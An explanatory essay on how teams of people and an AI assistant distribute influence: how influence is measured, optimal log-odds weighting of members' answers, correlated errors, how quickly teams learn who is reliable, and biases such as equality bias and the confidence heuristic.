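# Decision-making in teams of people and an AI: who gets influence, and whom the team learns to distrust

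## What is influence in a group, and how is it measured?

When a small group answers a question together, its members usually disagree at first and have to settle whose answer counts for more. Psychologists, sociologists and mathematicians have studied for decades how people do this. More recently, researchers have added an AI assistant that gives its own answer, which the human members can follow, ignore or argue over. They study how much weight the group gives the assistant's answers, and how that weight changes after the group has seen the assistant be right or wrong a few times.

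*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) records one such round, from an experiment in which teams of three students and an AI assistant played 25 rounds of trivia. Working alone, Players 1 and 3 had answered Berkshire and Player 2 had answered Hertfordshire. The AI's answer then appeared as Hertfordshire, which split the team two against two. In the chat, Player 1 wavered between the counties. Player 3 admitted to having no idea, then chose Hertfordshire "only because AI" was proposing it, and Player 1 eventually leaned the same way. Player 2's confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, although nobody had offered any facts about the question.

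### Influence as a table of shares

Influence, or weight, is the share that a member's answer has in another member's decision or in the team's. Each person divides shares that sum to 1 among the members, possibly including themselves. An influence matrix is a table of these shares with one row per person. The numbers below are invented, but they would fit the Hertfordshire round.

| Influence given by | to Player 1 | to Player 2 | to Player 3 | to the AI |
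|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (Berkshire) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Player 2 (Hertfordshire) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Player 3 (Berkshire) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Player 3 gives themselves almost no influence and gives the AI more than half. The table has three rows but four columns because the AI receives influence without giving any. Each column shows how much influence one member receives. The AI gets 0.45 on average, while Player 2 gets an average of 0.20 from the other two people. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, call the average a member receives from others their persuasiveness, and the share a person keeps their confidence. The usual baseline is the equal-weights rule, which gives every member the same influence whatever their record, or 0.25 in every cell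 for a group of four.

Influence is easily confused with expertise and appraisal. Expertise is the share of questions a member answers correctly alone, before seeing the others' answers. In the three rounds before the Hertfordshire question, the AI got all three right, Players 1 and 2 got two each, and Player 3 got one. An appraisal is one member's estimate of how good another member is at the task, and it may be badly wrong. Askarisichani and colleagues use "influence" and "appraisal" interchangeably, which is reasonable as long as people follow those they think well of. But the two can differ, because someone who already knows the answer to a question may think highly of a teammate and still not need their help with it.

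Comparing influence with expertise requires a task with a correct answer. Researchers call a task intellective if people can show that an answer is correct, as they can for a trivia question. Researchers also usually provide outcome feedback, telling the team the right answer after each decision, so that members can judge one another by accuracy as well as by manner and arguments.

A group that has worked together for a long time also has shared knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues named this a transactive memory system in 1985. Their definition, quoted in Theiner's *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013), combines the individuals' memories with the communication between them. If one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of car repairs, and each knows to ask the other, the couple can recall more than either could alone. Wegner's *Transactive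 Memory* (1987) presented the idea as a modern account of the "group mind", and Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe it as a shared division of cognitive labour. Much of the arrangement is tacit. Wegner, working with Erber and Raymond in 1991, expected that imposing a memory scheme on close couples might disturb the one they already had. Three strangers and an AI start without such a system and must build one from a few dozen rounds of feedback.

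Lewis's 2003 questionnaire, which UC San Diego lists among the key measures of transactive memory, has 15 items on whether team members specialise, find one another credible and coordinate well. An influence matrix allows a cruder check of whether better members get more influence, by comparing each member's share with their record. How much more they should get can be calculated from the members' accuracy. The check depends on measuring the shares accurately, and researchers have several ways of measuring them.

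### Four ways to measure influence

The oldest way to measure influence is to ask team members how much each person influenced them. In a 2020 experiment by Askarisichani and colleagues, teams of four people answered 45 trivia questions. After every five questions, each person divided 100 imaginary chips among all four members, including themselves, according to how much each had mattered to that person's own final answers. People were to give themselves all 100 chips if the conversation had never swayed them, and none if it had led them to abandon their own approach. Each person's chip counts, divided by 100, form one row of the influence matrix. A later review, *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022), calls this the standard approach in the study of influence.

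Chip ratings rely on members to remember and honestly report what influenced them, which they may not know. The ratings are also slow to change, because the instructions asked about all past problems. A member who lost faith in a teammate at question 40 still had to take the 39 earlier questions into account. The chips covered only the human members. Teams could also consult AI agents but rated those separately for accuracy, so the table cannot show whether an AI's influence reduced a teammate's.

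Musaffar and colleagues moved the question to before the truth comes out. After the discussion, each player staked points on the three players and the AI, and the team scored the points that had gone to members with the right answer. Write *A* for the three-by-four influence matrix and *p* for a list of four entries, 1 for each member who was right and 0 for each who was wrong. The score is then

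Score = **1**ᵀ*A p*,

which is a compact way of saying: add up the columns of the members who were right. In the invented table, if the answer is Hertfordshire, the columns of Player 2 and the AI add up to 0.80 + 1.35 = 2.15 out of a possible 3. If it is Berkshire, the team gets 0.85.

Staked points affect the score, unlike chips, and they are recorded every round, but they are still an imperfect measure of what players think of each other. Player 2 and the AI gave the same answer, so moving points between them doesn't change the score, and a player has no reason to divide them carefully. Musaffar and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the points that went to the option the AI chose, but this also counts points placed on any human who chose the same option. The scoring rule also favours staking everything on the likeliest answer. A player who is 60% sure of Hertfordshire expects 0.60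 from staking everything on it, and only 0.52 from splitting the points 60 to 40. A player who splits them anyway may be cautious, polite, or unaware of the arithmetic. Finally, the points depend on the answer as well as the member who gave it, because anyone who knows the county will back whoever named it, even if that is the worst player on the team.

A third approach is to have people commit to an answer, show them the advice, and then let them change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, 20 of which used some version of this procedure. The simplest statistics are the switch fraction, the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice, and the agreement fraction, the share in which they end up agreeing with the AI. Agreement can be a very misleading measure of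 influence, because two sources that are both usually right will agree most of the time even if neither influences the other. Switching is better evidence, but a person who agreed with the AI from the start has no reason to switch, so the switch fraction doesn't capture how much the AI's support strengthened their view. In a group, it can also be unclear whom a person followed. Player 3, for example, switched to an answer that both Player 2 and the AI had given, and only the chat shows which of them prompted the change.

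The bluntest measure is whether a team turns the AI off. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of up to three people played a quiz tournament with two AI teammates, which could buzz in and answer some questions on the team's behalf. A wrong early buzz lost points and locked the whole team out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. Unlike switching, which responds to an answer already on the screen, muting is a decision about delegation that the team makes before knowing what the AI would have said.

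Muting the AI affects the team's score, and it can be measured without a questionnaire. But the AI is either muted or not, and the choice is the team's, so the measure cannot show which members wanted the AI muted. A team that mutes the AI may also value its suggestions. In this tournament, a muted AI's suggestions still appeared on the questions that the team discussed together, and a team could reasonably think an AI reckless on the buzzer but worth hearing in discussion. Gor and colleagues add that having to act before each question may have inflated the rate of muting.

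### Trust, reliance and getting it right

These measures don't capture how people feel about the AI. Most researchers now define trust as an attitude: a person's belief, under uncertainty, that a system will help them reach their goal. They measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the AI's advice or leaving it switched on. When researchers infer a loss of trust from a fall in staked points, they have observed something closer to reliance.

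The distinction matters because trust and reliance often do not move together. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and may have to rely on one they do not much trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students choosing between human experts and AI systems trusted the experts more but relied on the AI more. According to the paper, trust followed the students' view of how much each source knew, while reliance followed social considerations, on which the AI did better. The evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it shows that trust and reliance can diverge but not how often they do in a team with points at stake. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) makes a tighter comparison between the trust that users report after one problem and whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next, counting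 only cases where they initially disagreed with it. Earlier studies had looked at people's general propensity to trust, which did not predict reliance.

More reliance is not always better, since the AI is sometimes wrong. When a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right, the person can make two errors. Over-reliance is giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer when the AI offers the correct one. Some researchers define these errors more broadly. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliant, even though the AI may not have influenced the answer. The narrower definitions require a record of the person's first answer, which is a large part of the argument for the two-step procedure.

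With two AIs the bookkeeping gets harder. Gor and colleagues define both errors as conditional probabilities:

- over-reliance = P(team switches | first answer right, at least one AI wrong)
- under-reliance = P(team does not switch | first answer wrong, correct answer somewhere in the AIs' output)

Each rate is a share of the occasions on which that error was possible, so it is a poor guide to how many questions the team got wrong because of that error. Some errors also count towards neither rate. Suppose a team starts out wrong, sees one AI that is right and one that is wrong, and switches to the wrong AI's answer. That is neither under-reliance, since the team did switch, nor over-reliance, since it had no correct answer to give up. The team lacked discernment, the ability to pick the correct source when sources disagree. If exactly one of two AIs is right, choosing between them by coin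 toss gives a discernment of 50%, a natural benchmark.

### Why a group is more than several pairs

Most research on people working with AI has paired one person with one machine. A single number then describes the whole influence matrix, because the person keeps whatever influence they do not give the AI. With three people and an AI, each person's row has four entries that sum to 1, so three numbers describe each row and nine describe the matrix. A person who loses faith in the AI must now reassign that influence, and may give it to a good teammate or a bad one. Askarisichani and colleagues note in their 2022 review that a group's performance also depends on who influences whom, so it is not the sum of its members' performances.

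Members of a group also see one another's answers and talk, and so they can defer to a person who is deferring to the AI. The classic model of opinion change, which the same review traces to French, Harary and DeGroot, makes it possible to put a number on this. In each round of talk, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions in the group, using the shares in their own row. In the invented table, Player 1 gives the AI 0.35 directly. After a second round of averaging, the AI's original answer accounts for

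0.30 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.625

of Player 1's opinion. The first three terms are the AI's view coming back through Player 1's own revised opinion and those of the two teammates. The last term has a 1 in it because the AI, which listens to nobody, has not moved. If the averaging went on for ever the AI would end up with everything. Real people are more stubborn than that, and a later version of the model by Friedkin and Johnsen keeps pulling each person back towards their own first opinion:

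*x*ᵢ(*k*+1) = (1 − *w*ᵢᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*k*) + *w*ᵢᵢ *x*ᵢ(0).

Here *x*ᵢ(*k*) is person *i*'s opinion after *k* rounds of discussion, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* gives to *j*'s opinion, and *w*ᵢᵢ is the weight that *i* gives to their own. When people give more weight to their own opinions, the AI gains less influence indirectly through other people.

A direct measure of influence will miss some of this. When asked to assign chips after the Hertfordshire round, Player 1 might well give 15 to Player 3, even though Player 3 was only passing on what the AI said.

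## How should a group weight its members' answers?

How much influence a team should give its AI assistant can be calculated if we assume that members answer independently, that the team knows each member's expertise, and that the question has two options, equally likely beforehand. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that, under these assumptions, the team will be right most often if it weights each member's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of their odds of being right, where *p* is their expertise.

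Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the strong members gives the right answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an equal vote. A weighted vote reaches 92.7%, because the strong members decide the answer whenever they agree and the weak ones break the tie when they don't.

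### More than two options

Trivia questions often have more than two options. Suppose there are *m* of them, and that a member who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones. If Hertfordshire is correct, the member names it with probability *p*. If Berkshire is correct, the member names Hertfordshire with probability (1 − *p*)/(*m* − 1). So hearing "Hertfordshire" from this member multiplies the odds of Hertfordshire against Berkshire by

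*p*(*m* − 1)/(1 − *p*).

When members answer independently, each answer multiplies the odds that an option is correct by some ratio. Adding the logarithms of these ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so each member's weight is the logarithm of their ratio. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no other way of combining the answers, by voting or otherwise, does better with the same information.

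With four options, an AI that is right 75% of the time has a ratio of 0.75 × 3/0.25 = 9, and a person who is right 50% of the time has a ratio of 3. Their weights are log 9 and log 3. Since log 9 is twice log 3, two people who agree with each other have the same combined weight as the AI. If the AI names Hertfordshire and two people name Berkshire, each county has a 45% chance of being right, and the other two options have 5% each. Under the equal-weights rule, the two people would outvote the AI. In a team of three such people and the AI, the log-odds weights give the AI an influence share of 0.40 and each person a share of 0.20.

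A player who does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a player who is right 40% of the time still gets some influence (a weight of log 2). On yes-or-no questions, 40% would be worse than guessing.

The table gives the accuracy of this four-member team under several rules, assuming it breaks ties at random. In the right-hand column, the AI's accuracy has dropped to 35%.

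| How the team decides | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| Equal-weights rule | 72.9% | 58.5% |
| Shares of 0.40 for the AI, 0.20 per person | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| Log-odds weights for the AI's current accuracy | 77.1% | 60.6% |

While the AI is good, ideal weighting beats following the AI by about two points, and equal weighting does worse than following it. But equal weighting is within about four points of the best in both columns, while a team that keeps its old weights after the AI gets worse loses eleven points. Teams may therefore lose less than one would expect by weighting their members almost equally.

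Ai and colleagues show that weighting members' answers beats following the best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as everyone else's combined. Three people who are each right 50% of the time have a combined weight of log 27, and an AI reaches that weight when it is right 90% of the time. Above that accuracy, the team should follow the AI even when all three people agree on a different answer.

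The exact weights matter less than which side wins each possible split. Shapley and Grofman note that their group of five would make the same decisions whether the strong members had weights of 0.26 each and the weak ones 0.16, or the strong had 0.47 and the weak 0.02. Equal weights can be optimal even when members differ in accuracy. With three people who are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time, a simple majority is as good as any rule. If the second person were right only 55% of the time, the group should always follow the best member.

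### When members share errors

These results assume that members make errors independently, which isn't true of people who listen to one another. Player 3 chose Hertfordshire because the AI had, so counting Player 3's answer as a separate vote would have counted the AI's answer twice.

Occasional copying is enough to change which answer the group should choose. Suppose again that the AI favours Hertfordshire and two people favour Berkshire, but that the second person repeats the first one's answer on a fifth of questions. Their agreement then multiplies the odds of Berkshire by 5.4 instead of 9, and the odds favour the AI's answer by five to three. If the second person copies half the time, the multiplier falls to 3.9, barely more than one person's answer would give alone.

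Collecting answers before anyone talks prevents copying, but members can still make the same mistake. Suppose everyone can rule out two of the four counties, and the people guess between the remaining two. They are right 50% of the time, so the formula gives each of them log 3. But their votes carry no information about which of the two is correct, even if ten of them agree. The formula goes wrong because it treats agreement on a wrong answer as an unlikely coincidence.

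Shared errors also limit what a team gains by adding members. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for averages of numerical estimates, in which *J* judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two.

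Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, find a similar limit when AI models vote on true-or-false questions. In their model, each AI's chance of error depends partly on a difficulty that all the AIs share and partly on noise of its own. As the number of AIs grows, the error rate of the best possible vote falls only as far as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

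where α is the accuracy of each AI, ρ is the correlation between the underlying variables that determine their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 17%. On some questions the shared difficulty is great enough that most of the AIs are wrong, and adding more of them only enlarges the wrong majority.

This makes variety worth some loss of accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if AIs' errors were independent, the best set would be the most accurate ones. To illustrate correlated errors, they give a medical question on which four models from different companies, averaging 72% accuracy, outvoted their one mistaken member. A set of GPT models averaging 81% mostly made the same mistake. That is one hand-picked question, but their method of choosing models by how much new information each adds also beat choosing by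 accuracy on three datasets.

For groups of people, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting members into blocs that tend to err together, finding the best way for each bloc to decide, and then weighting each bloc as a single voter. A player who always copies the AI would belong to the AI's bloc and add nothing to its weight. Members' answers can also be related in ways other than shared errors. Shapley and Grofman imagine three advisers facing a yes-or-no question, where one is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which. If all three agree, all three must be wrong, so the group should do the opposite.

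### Why staked points are hard to read

Log-odds weights are for choosing an answer, and a team that has to stake points on its members should not stake them in the same proportions. The score that Musaffar and colleagues used favours staking everything on the likeliest answer, because a player's expected score is

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*q*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is the share placed on member *j*, and *q*ⱼ is the probability that *j* is right this time, given everyone's answers. This is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can never exceed the largest of them.

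Suppose the AI and one person in the same team choose Hertfordshire and the other two people choose Berkshire. The odds are 27 to 9, with 1 for each of the other options, so Hertfordshire has a 71% chance of being right and Berkshire 24%. Staking all the points on Hertfordshire earns 0.71 on average. A player who knows everyone's expertise exactly and divides the points to match, with 0.40 for the AI and 0.20 for each person, earns 0.52 on average.

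Musaffar and colleagues write that their score "encourages an accurate appraisal of team members", but it rewards accurate appraisals only when they help a player find the most likely answer. Players may therefore spread their points out of hedging or habit as well as trust. With a logarithmic score, in which a player earns the logarithm of the share placed on the right answer, players would do best to distribute points according to their actual probabilities. Changes in how a player distributes points are easier to interpret than the distribution at any one time, since a player who always hedges to the same degree has no reason to start moving points away from the AI.

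### How many questions it takes to learn who is good

So far the team has known everyone's expertise. In practice it has to estimate it from a record of right and wrong answers, and short records are noisy. A common rule of thumb is to treat a difference as real once it is at least two standard errors, the standard error being the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate. If two players each answer *n* questions independently, the standard error of the difference between their records is

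√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*).

Setting the true gap equal to twice this and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 4[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Telling a 60% player from a 45% player takes 4 × (0.24 + 0.2475)/0.0225, or about 87 questions. Detecting a fall in an AI's accuracy from 75% to 35% takes 4 × (0.1875 + 0.2275)/0.16, or about 10 questions before the fall and 10 after. Large gaps take far fewer questions to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Even telling a 75% AI from a 50% person takes 28 questions, slightly more than the 25 rounds that Musaffar's teams played.

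Two standard errors is a debatable threshold. It is lenient in one respect, because after 87 questions the observed gap would still fall short of it about half the time. The team would need about 175 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching it. But a team can sensibly back whoever is ahead without being that certain. The 60% player will be ahead of the 45% player about two-thirds of the time after ten questions, and about 82% of the time after 25.

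Teammates also answer the same questions, which can make them easier to compare. Only the questions that exactly one of them gets right tell the team anything about which is better. If *d* is the share of such questions and *g* is the gap in expertise, the number needed becomes

*n* = 4(*d* − *g*²)/*g*².

If the two players err independently, *d* is 0.51 and the team still needs 87 questions. If they tend to find the same questions easy, they split less often, and the better player is right in a larger share of the splits. With *d* at 0.35, the team needs 58 questions. In the extreme case, the weaker player never gets a question right that the stronger one misses, so *d* is 0.15 and the team needs only 23. Overlap between the players makes a second opinion less valuable, but it also makes it easier to see whose opinion is better, provided the team remembers who was right when the two disagreed.

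Comparing an AI before and after its accuracy falls lacks this advantage, because the questions are different. Musaffar and colleagues report average accuracy of 63% on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, a gap almost twice as large as the one between the two players above. A team that moved on to harder questions might wrongly conclude that its AI had got worse, unless it checked whether the people's accuracy had fallen too. In the Musaffar experiment, the mix of easy and hard questions hardly changed, and hard questions made up 47% of the early rounds and 49% of the later ones.

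A team that must decide with little data also has to be careful with the log-odds formula. Before the Hertfordshire question, the AI had got three out of three right, so the formula would give it infinite weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) avoids this by starting everyone with an imaginary record of α right answers and β wrong ones. With two options, a member who then gets *k* out of *n* right has a weight of log((α + *k*)/(β + *n* − *k*)). With four options, the ratio inside the logarithm is three times as large.

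Starting everyone with one right answer and one wrong gives the AI a ratio of 12, Players 1 and 2 a ratio of 4.5 each, and Player 3 a ratio of 2. The AI and Player 2 had chosen Hertfordshire, so with four options the odds would favour it by 54 to 9, or six to one. Starting everyone with five right and five wrong reduces the odds to less than two to one. After three questions, much of the team's confidence should therefore come from what it believed about its members before the game.

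Berend and Kontorovich also simulated groups of five experts. Log-odds weights calculated directly from the record began to beat a cruder weight, the expert's observed accuracy minus one half, after about 13 questions per expert in one simulation and about 60 in another. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, likewise prefer a simple linear weight, *mp* − 1, when the estimates of accuracy are noisy. This gives the 75% AI a weight of 2 and the 50% person a weight of 1, the same ratio as log 9 to log 3. An AI with three right answers out of three gets a weight of 3.

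## Do people give more influence to their better teammates?

People tend to give more influence to teammates who are right more often, but the differences are small. The most direct evidence comes from the 2020 trivia experiment in which Askarisichani and colleagues measured influence with chips. In the experiment, 31 teams answered questions with four options each. Members answered alone, saw one another's answers, and then tried to agree on a joint answer in a chat. The screen then showed the correct answer, but members had to keep track of one another's records themselves. After the discussion, a team could consult one of four AI agents, though it lost points for doing so even if the AI was right. The AIs received no chips.

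By the end, the correlation between a member's expertise and the average influence their teammates gave them was 0.35, so expertise accounts for about 12% of the variation in influence. If both quantities follow bell curves, the more accurate of two randomly chosen people gets more influence about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if people handed out chips at random.

A correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in influence are. It would still be 0.35 if everyone moved their chips nine-tenths of the way back towards 25 each. A regression by Askarisichani and colleagues gives the size of the differences. In it, the influence a person receives is about 0.13 + 0.20 × expertise. The table shows the results of this formula for the accuracies of one real team from the experiment, alongside the log-odds weights for four options.

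| Member's expertise | Influence received, according to the regression | Share under log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 58% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 49% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 36% | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The middle column adds up to slightly less than 1 because people tend to keep more than a quarter of the chips for themselves. The best player gets 1.3 times as much influence as the worst, whereas the log-odds formula would give the best player 3.7 times as much. Across all the teams, average shares were so close to equal that Askarisichani and colleagues consider putting 0.25 in every cell a competitive guess at a team's influence matrix.

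Such flat weights would reduce a team's accuracy very little if the better members had the larger weights. If the four people in the table made errors independently and decided by a weighted vote, they would be right 69.1% of the time with equal weights, 72.9% with the regression's weights and 73.5% with log-odds weights. Most of the gain comes from breaking ties in favour of the better players, and slightly larger weights for them are enough to do that. But the regression describes an average over many people, and with a correlation of 0.35 a particular team will often weight its members in the wrong order.

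In about 74% of teams, all the members eventually named the same person as the most influential, and in about another 23% they settled on two people tied for first. In the team in the table, the members recognised the 70% player early on. The 74% and 23% figures measure only agreement, so they may include teams that agreed on the wrong person.

### The bias towards equal weights

Pairs of people also give each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much they differ in competence, and they do so even when they have far more evidence about each other. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) call this equality bias in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*.

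In the experiment, 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs on 256 rounds of a visual task. In each round, a faint target appeared in one of two brief displays, and each man privately chose a display and rated his confidence. If the two disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for both. According to University College London's account of the work, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015), the better member of a pair was right in about 70% of disagreements but went along with his partner more than 40% of the time. The weaker member, who was right in about 30% of disagreements, deferred only about half the time.

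According to the university's account, the logical rates of deference are 30% and 70%, but that holds only for someone who can tell which disagreements his partner has got right. Someone who knows only the overall record should never defer to the weaker partner. If he always keeps his own answer, he is right in 70% of disagreements, but if he defers in a random 30% of them, he is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. By this standard, the bias is larger than the published comparison suggests. How much larger depends on how well the men could use confidence to choose when to defer.

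The bias persisted when the experimenters showed both men how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker man, and when they paid for correct decisions. The results did not differ significantly between the three countries. In its account of the study, the university concludes that equality bias "appears to be a universal human trait", but pairs of men doing one perceptual task are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

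Bahador Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people give others an equal say to share the blame for mistakes. Weaker members may also want to feel included, and stronger ones may not want to shut anyone out. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, adds that equal treatment may avoid conflict. Under any of these explanations, people could know which of them is better and still give each other an equal say. If so, influence understates what people have learned about each other, and better information alone won't much change how they weigh each other's opinions.

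### Weak judges and confident ones

Askarisichani and colleagues also tested whether weaker members are worse at recognising experts. They measured how uneven each person's row of the influence matrix was by summing the squared differences between its shares and 0.25. Better players had modestly more uneven rows. The regression implies that a 70% player's row is about a fifth more uneven than a 36% player's. In their 2022 review, Askarisichani and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overestimate themselves, and suggest that unskilled people also fail to see differences in others' ability.

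The evidence for that reading is indirect. The measure includes the share that people keep for themselves, so a good player who mostly relies on their own knowledge will have an uneven row even if they can't tell which of their three teammates are better. An uneven row may also favour the wrong person. A more direct test would leave out the share each person keeps and compare the other three shares with those teammates' records. Research on classroom teams by Davison and colleagues, which the 2020 paper cites, provides some independent support. In that research, low performers overrated weak teammates and underrated strong ones.

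The remaining hypothesis was that confident people receive more influence. Confidence, measured as the share a person keeps, had a correlation of 0.22 with the influence they received. This could be partly because better players are more confident, but confidence still predicted influence when the regression also included accuracy. Someone who kept ten more chips could expect about one more chip from each teammate, while someone who got ten percentage points more of the questions right could expect nearly two.

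Teammates could not see how many chips a person had kept, so they must have been responding to something else, such as how that person wrote in the chat or how readily they gave way. Influence may also have made people more confident. In most people, the researchers found that changes in each helped to predict later changes in the other, but they had only nine measurements per person, which is very few for separating cause from effect.

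Giving more weight to people who seem sure is known as the confidence heuristic. In a 1970 study of jury-style discussions, London and colleagues found that persuaders differed significantly from the people they persuaded only in how much confidence they expressed. The heuristic is reasonable if people are surer when they know more, but it gives a weak player too much influence when they express as much confidence as a strong one.

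*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes earlier experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people who disagreed about a faint image talked until they reached a joint decision. Pairs with similar perceptual ability outperformed their better member, but pairs in which one person was much worse did not. The proposed explanation is that people convey only how confident they feel, which mixes what they saw with how reliable their perception is, and the listener can't separate the two.

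A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose each person's impression is the true signal plus random noise, and define their sensitivity *s* as one divided by the size of the noise. Each person reports their impression divided by their noise, and the pair adds the two reports together. The signal in the total is proportional to *s*₁ + *s*₂, while independent noise makes the total √2 times as noisy as one report. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

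(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2,

which is higher than the better member's, *s*₁, only if *s*₂/*s*₁ is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* gives the threshold in Bahrami's experiment as 0.4.

If the pair knew both sensitivities and weighted the reports accordingly, their joint sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is always higher than *s*₁. With a partner who has 30% of the better member's sensitivity, the pair would be about 4% more sensitive than the better member alone. If they took both people's confidence at face value, they would be about 8% less sensitive than the better member.

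*Making better decisions in groups* reports that people also adjust their confidence to match each other's, which makes the difference between them even harder to see. Discussion can partly correct for this. *Does interaction matter?*, a 2014 study of pairs, found that talking worked somewhat better than simply adopting the more confident person's answer. The pairs learned after every decision who had been right, so they could work out whose confidence to trust.

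### Finding the best member without being told the answer

Groups sometimes recognise expertise without such feedback. In *Using Relative Confidence Judgments to Evaluate Group Effectiveness* (1995), groups made numerical estimates for which nobody could demonstrate the right answer. Members often identified the most accurate person among them, and the groups were at least as accurate as their best member nearly 40% of the time. In the other cases, more than 60%, the group would have done better to adopt its best member's estimate.

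Henry, Strickland and colleagues (1996), in *Helping Groups Determine Their Most Accurate Member*, investigated outcome feedback as a remedy. *Does interaction matter?* reports that, in earlier research, feedback did help groups identify their more accurate members. It adds, however, that pairs doing the visual task came to outperform their better member even without feedback, and that feedback seemed only to speed this up.

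Without feedback, people can judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* describes online experiments from 2024 in which people learned about several advisers and then chose between them. With feedback, they overwhelmingly preferred the accurate ones. Without it, people doing a task about dates preferred advisers who tended to agree with them, while people doing a task about dots favoured both agreement and accuracy.

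People who are right more often than chance can sensibly judge advisers by how often they agree with them, but this takes many more questions than judging them by feedback. If a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and everyone errs independently, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with that person on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of questions, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time will agree on 52%. By the two-standard-error rule, distinguishing the two advisers takes about 1,240 questions using agreement, compared with 40 using feedback.

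Confidence makes it much easier to tell which adviser is better. If a person can identify questions on which they are right 90% of the time, they can judge the advisers on those alone. They will agree with the better adviser on 74% of these questions and with the worse one on 58%, and about 68 questions are enough to tell the two apart. A person who is guessing agrees equally often with both advisers, so they can't tell which is better this way.

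Weak players should be poor judges of expertise when nobody reveals the answers, but once they see the answers, they can count their teammates' successes as well as anyone can. The 31 trivia teams learned the correct answer every time, so lack of knowledge can't easily explain why their weak members distributed influence more evenly. Those members may have paid less attention to the records or been less willing to rank their teammates.

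### When people can choose whom to follow

People recognized expertise most clearly in an experiment that let them drop a source altogether. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) put online workers into groups of 12 to estimate the correlation shown in each of 20 scatter plots. Everyone in a group estimated the same number, but some saw clear plots while others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers. Nobody knew how good their own plots were. In most conditions, each person made a first guess, saw the guesses of the people they followed, and could then revise their own. After each round they could change whom they followed, following at most three people at a time.

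In one of the two experiments, Almaatouq and colleagues varied how much feedback the 702 participants received. When people saw everyone's performance, the correlation between a member's performance and their number of followers was 0.62. It was 0.3 when people saw only their own results, and 0.2 when they saw none. The researchers suggest that some correlation remained without feedback because someone who feels sure of an answer can infer that a person who disagrees is probably wrong.

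Showing everyone's performance also made people more accurate. Individual errors were 20% lower than when people saw only their own results, and 32% lower in rounds 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, after people had time to learn whom to follow. In the other experiment, with 719 participants and full feedback, letting people choose whom to follow reduced individual errors by 17% compared with fixing three random sources for each person, and by 36% in the same rounds.

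People also gave their neighbours different amounts of influence on different questions. The researchers measured the weight that people put on their own first guess as

(*u*₂ − *m*)/(*u*₁ − *m*),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are a person's first and final guesses and *m* is the average first guess of the people they follow. The result is 1 if the person ignores the others and 0 if they adopt the others' average. People tended to hold on to their first guesses more when those guesses were accurate. This helps to explain how even the best members gained from the group, since they could give way on the rounds where they were wrong.

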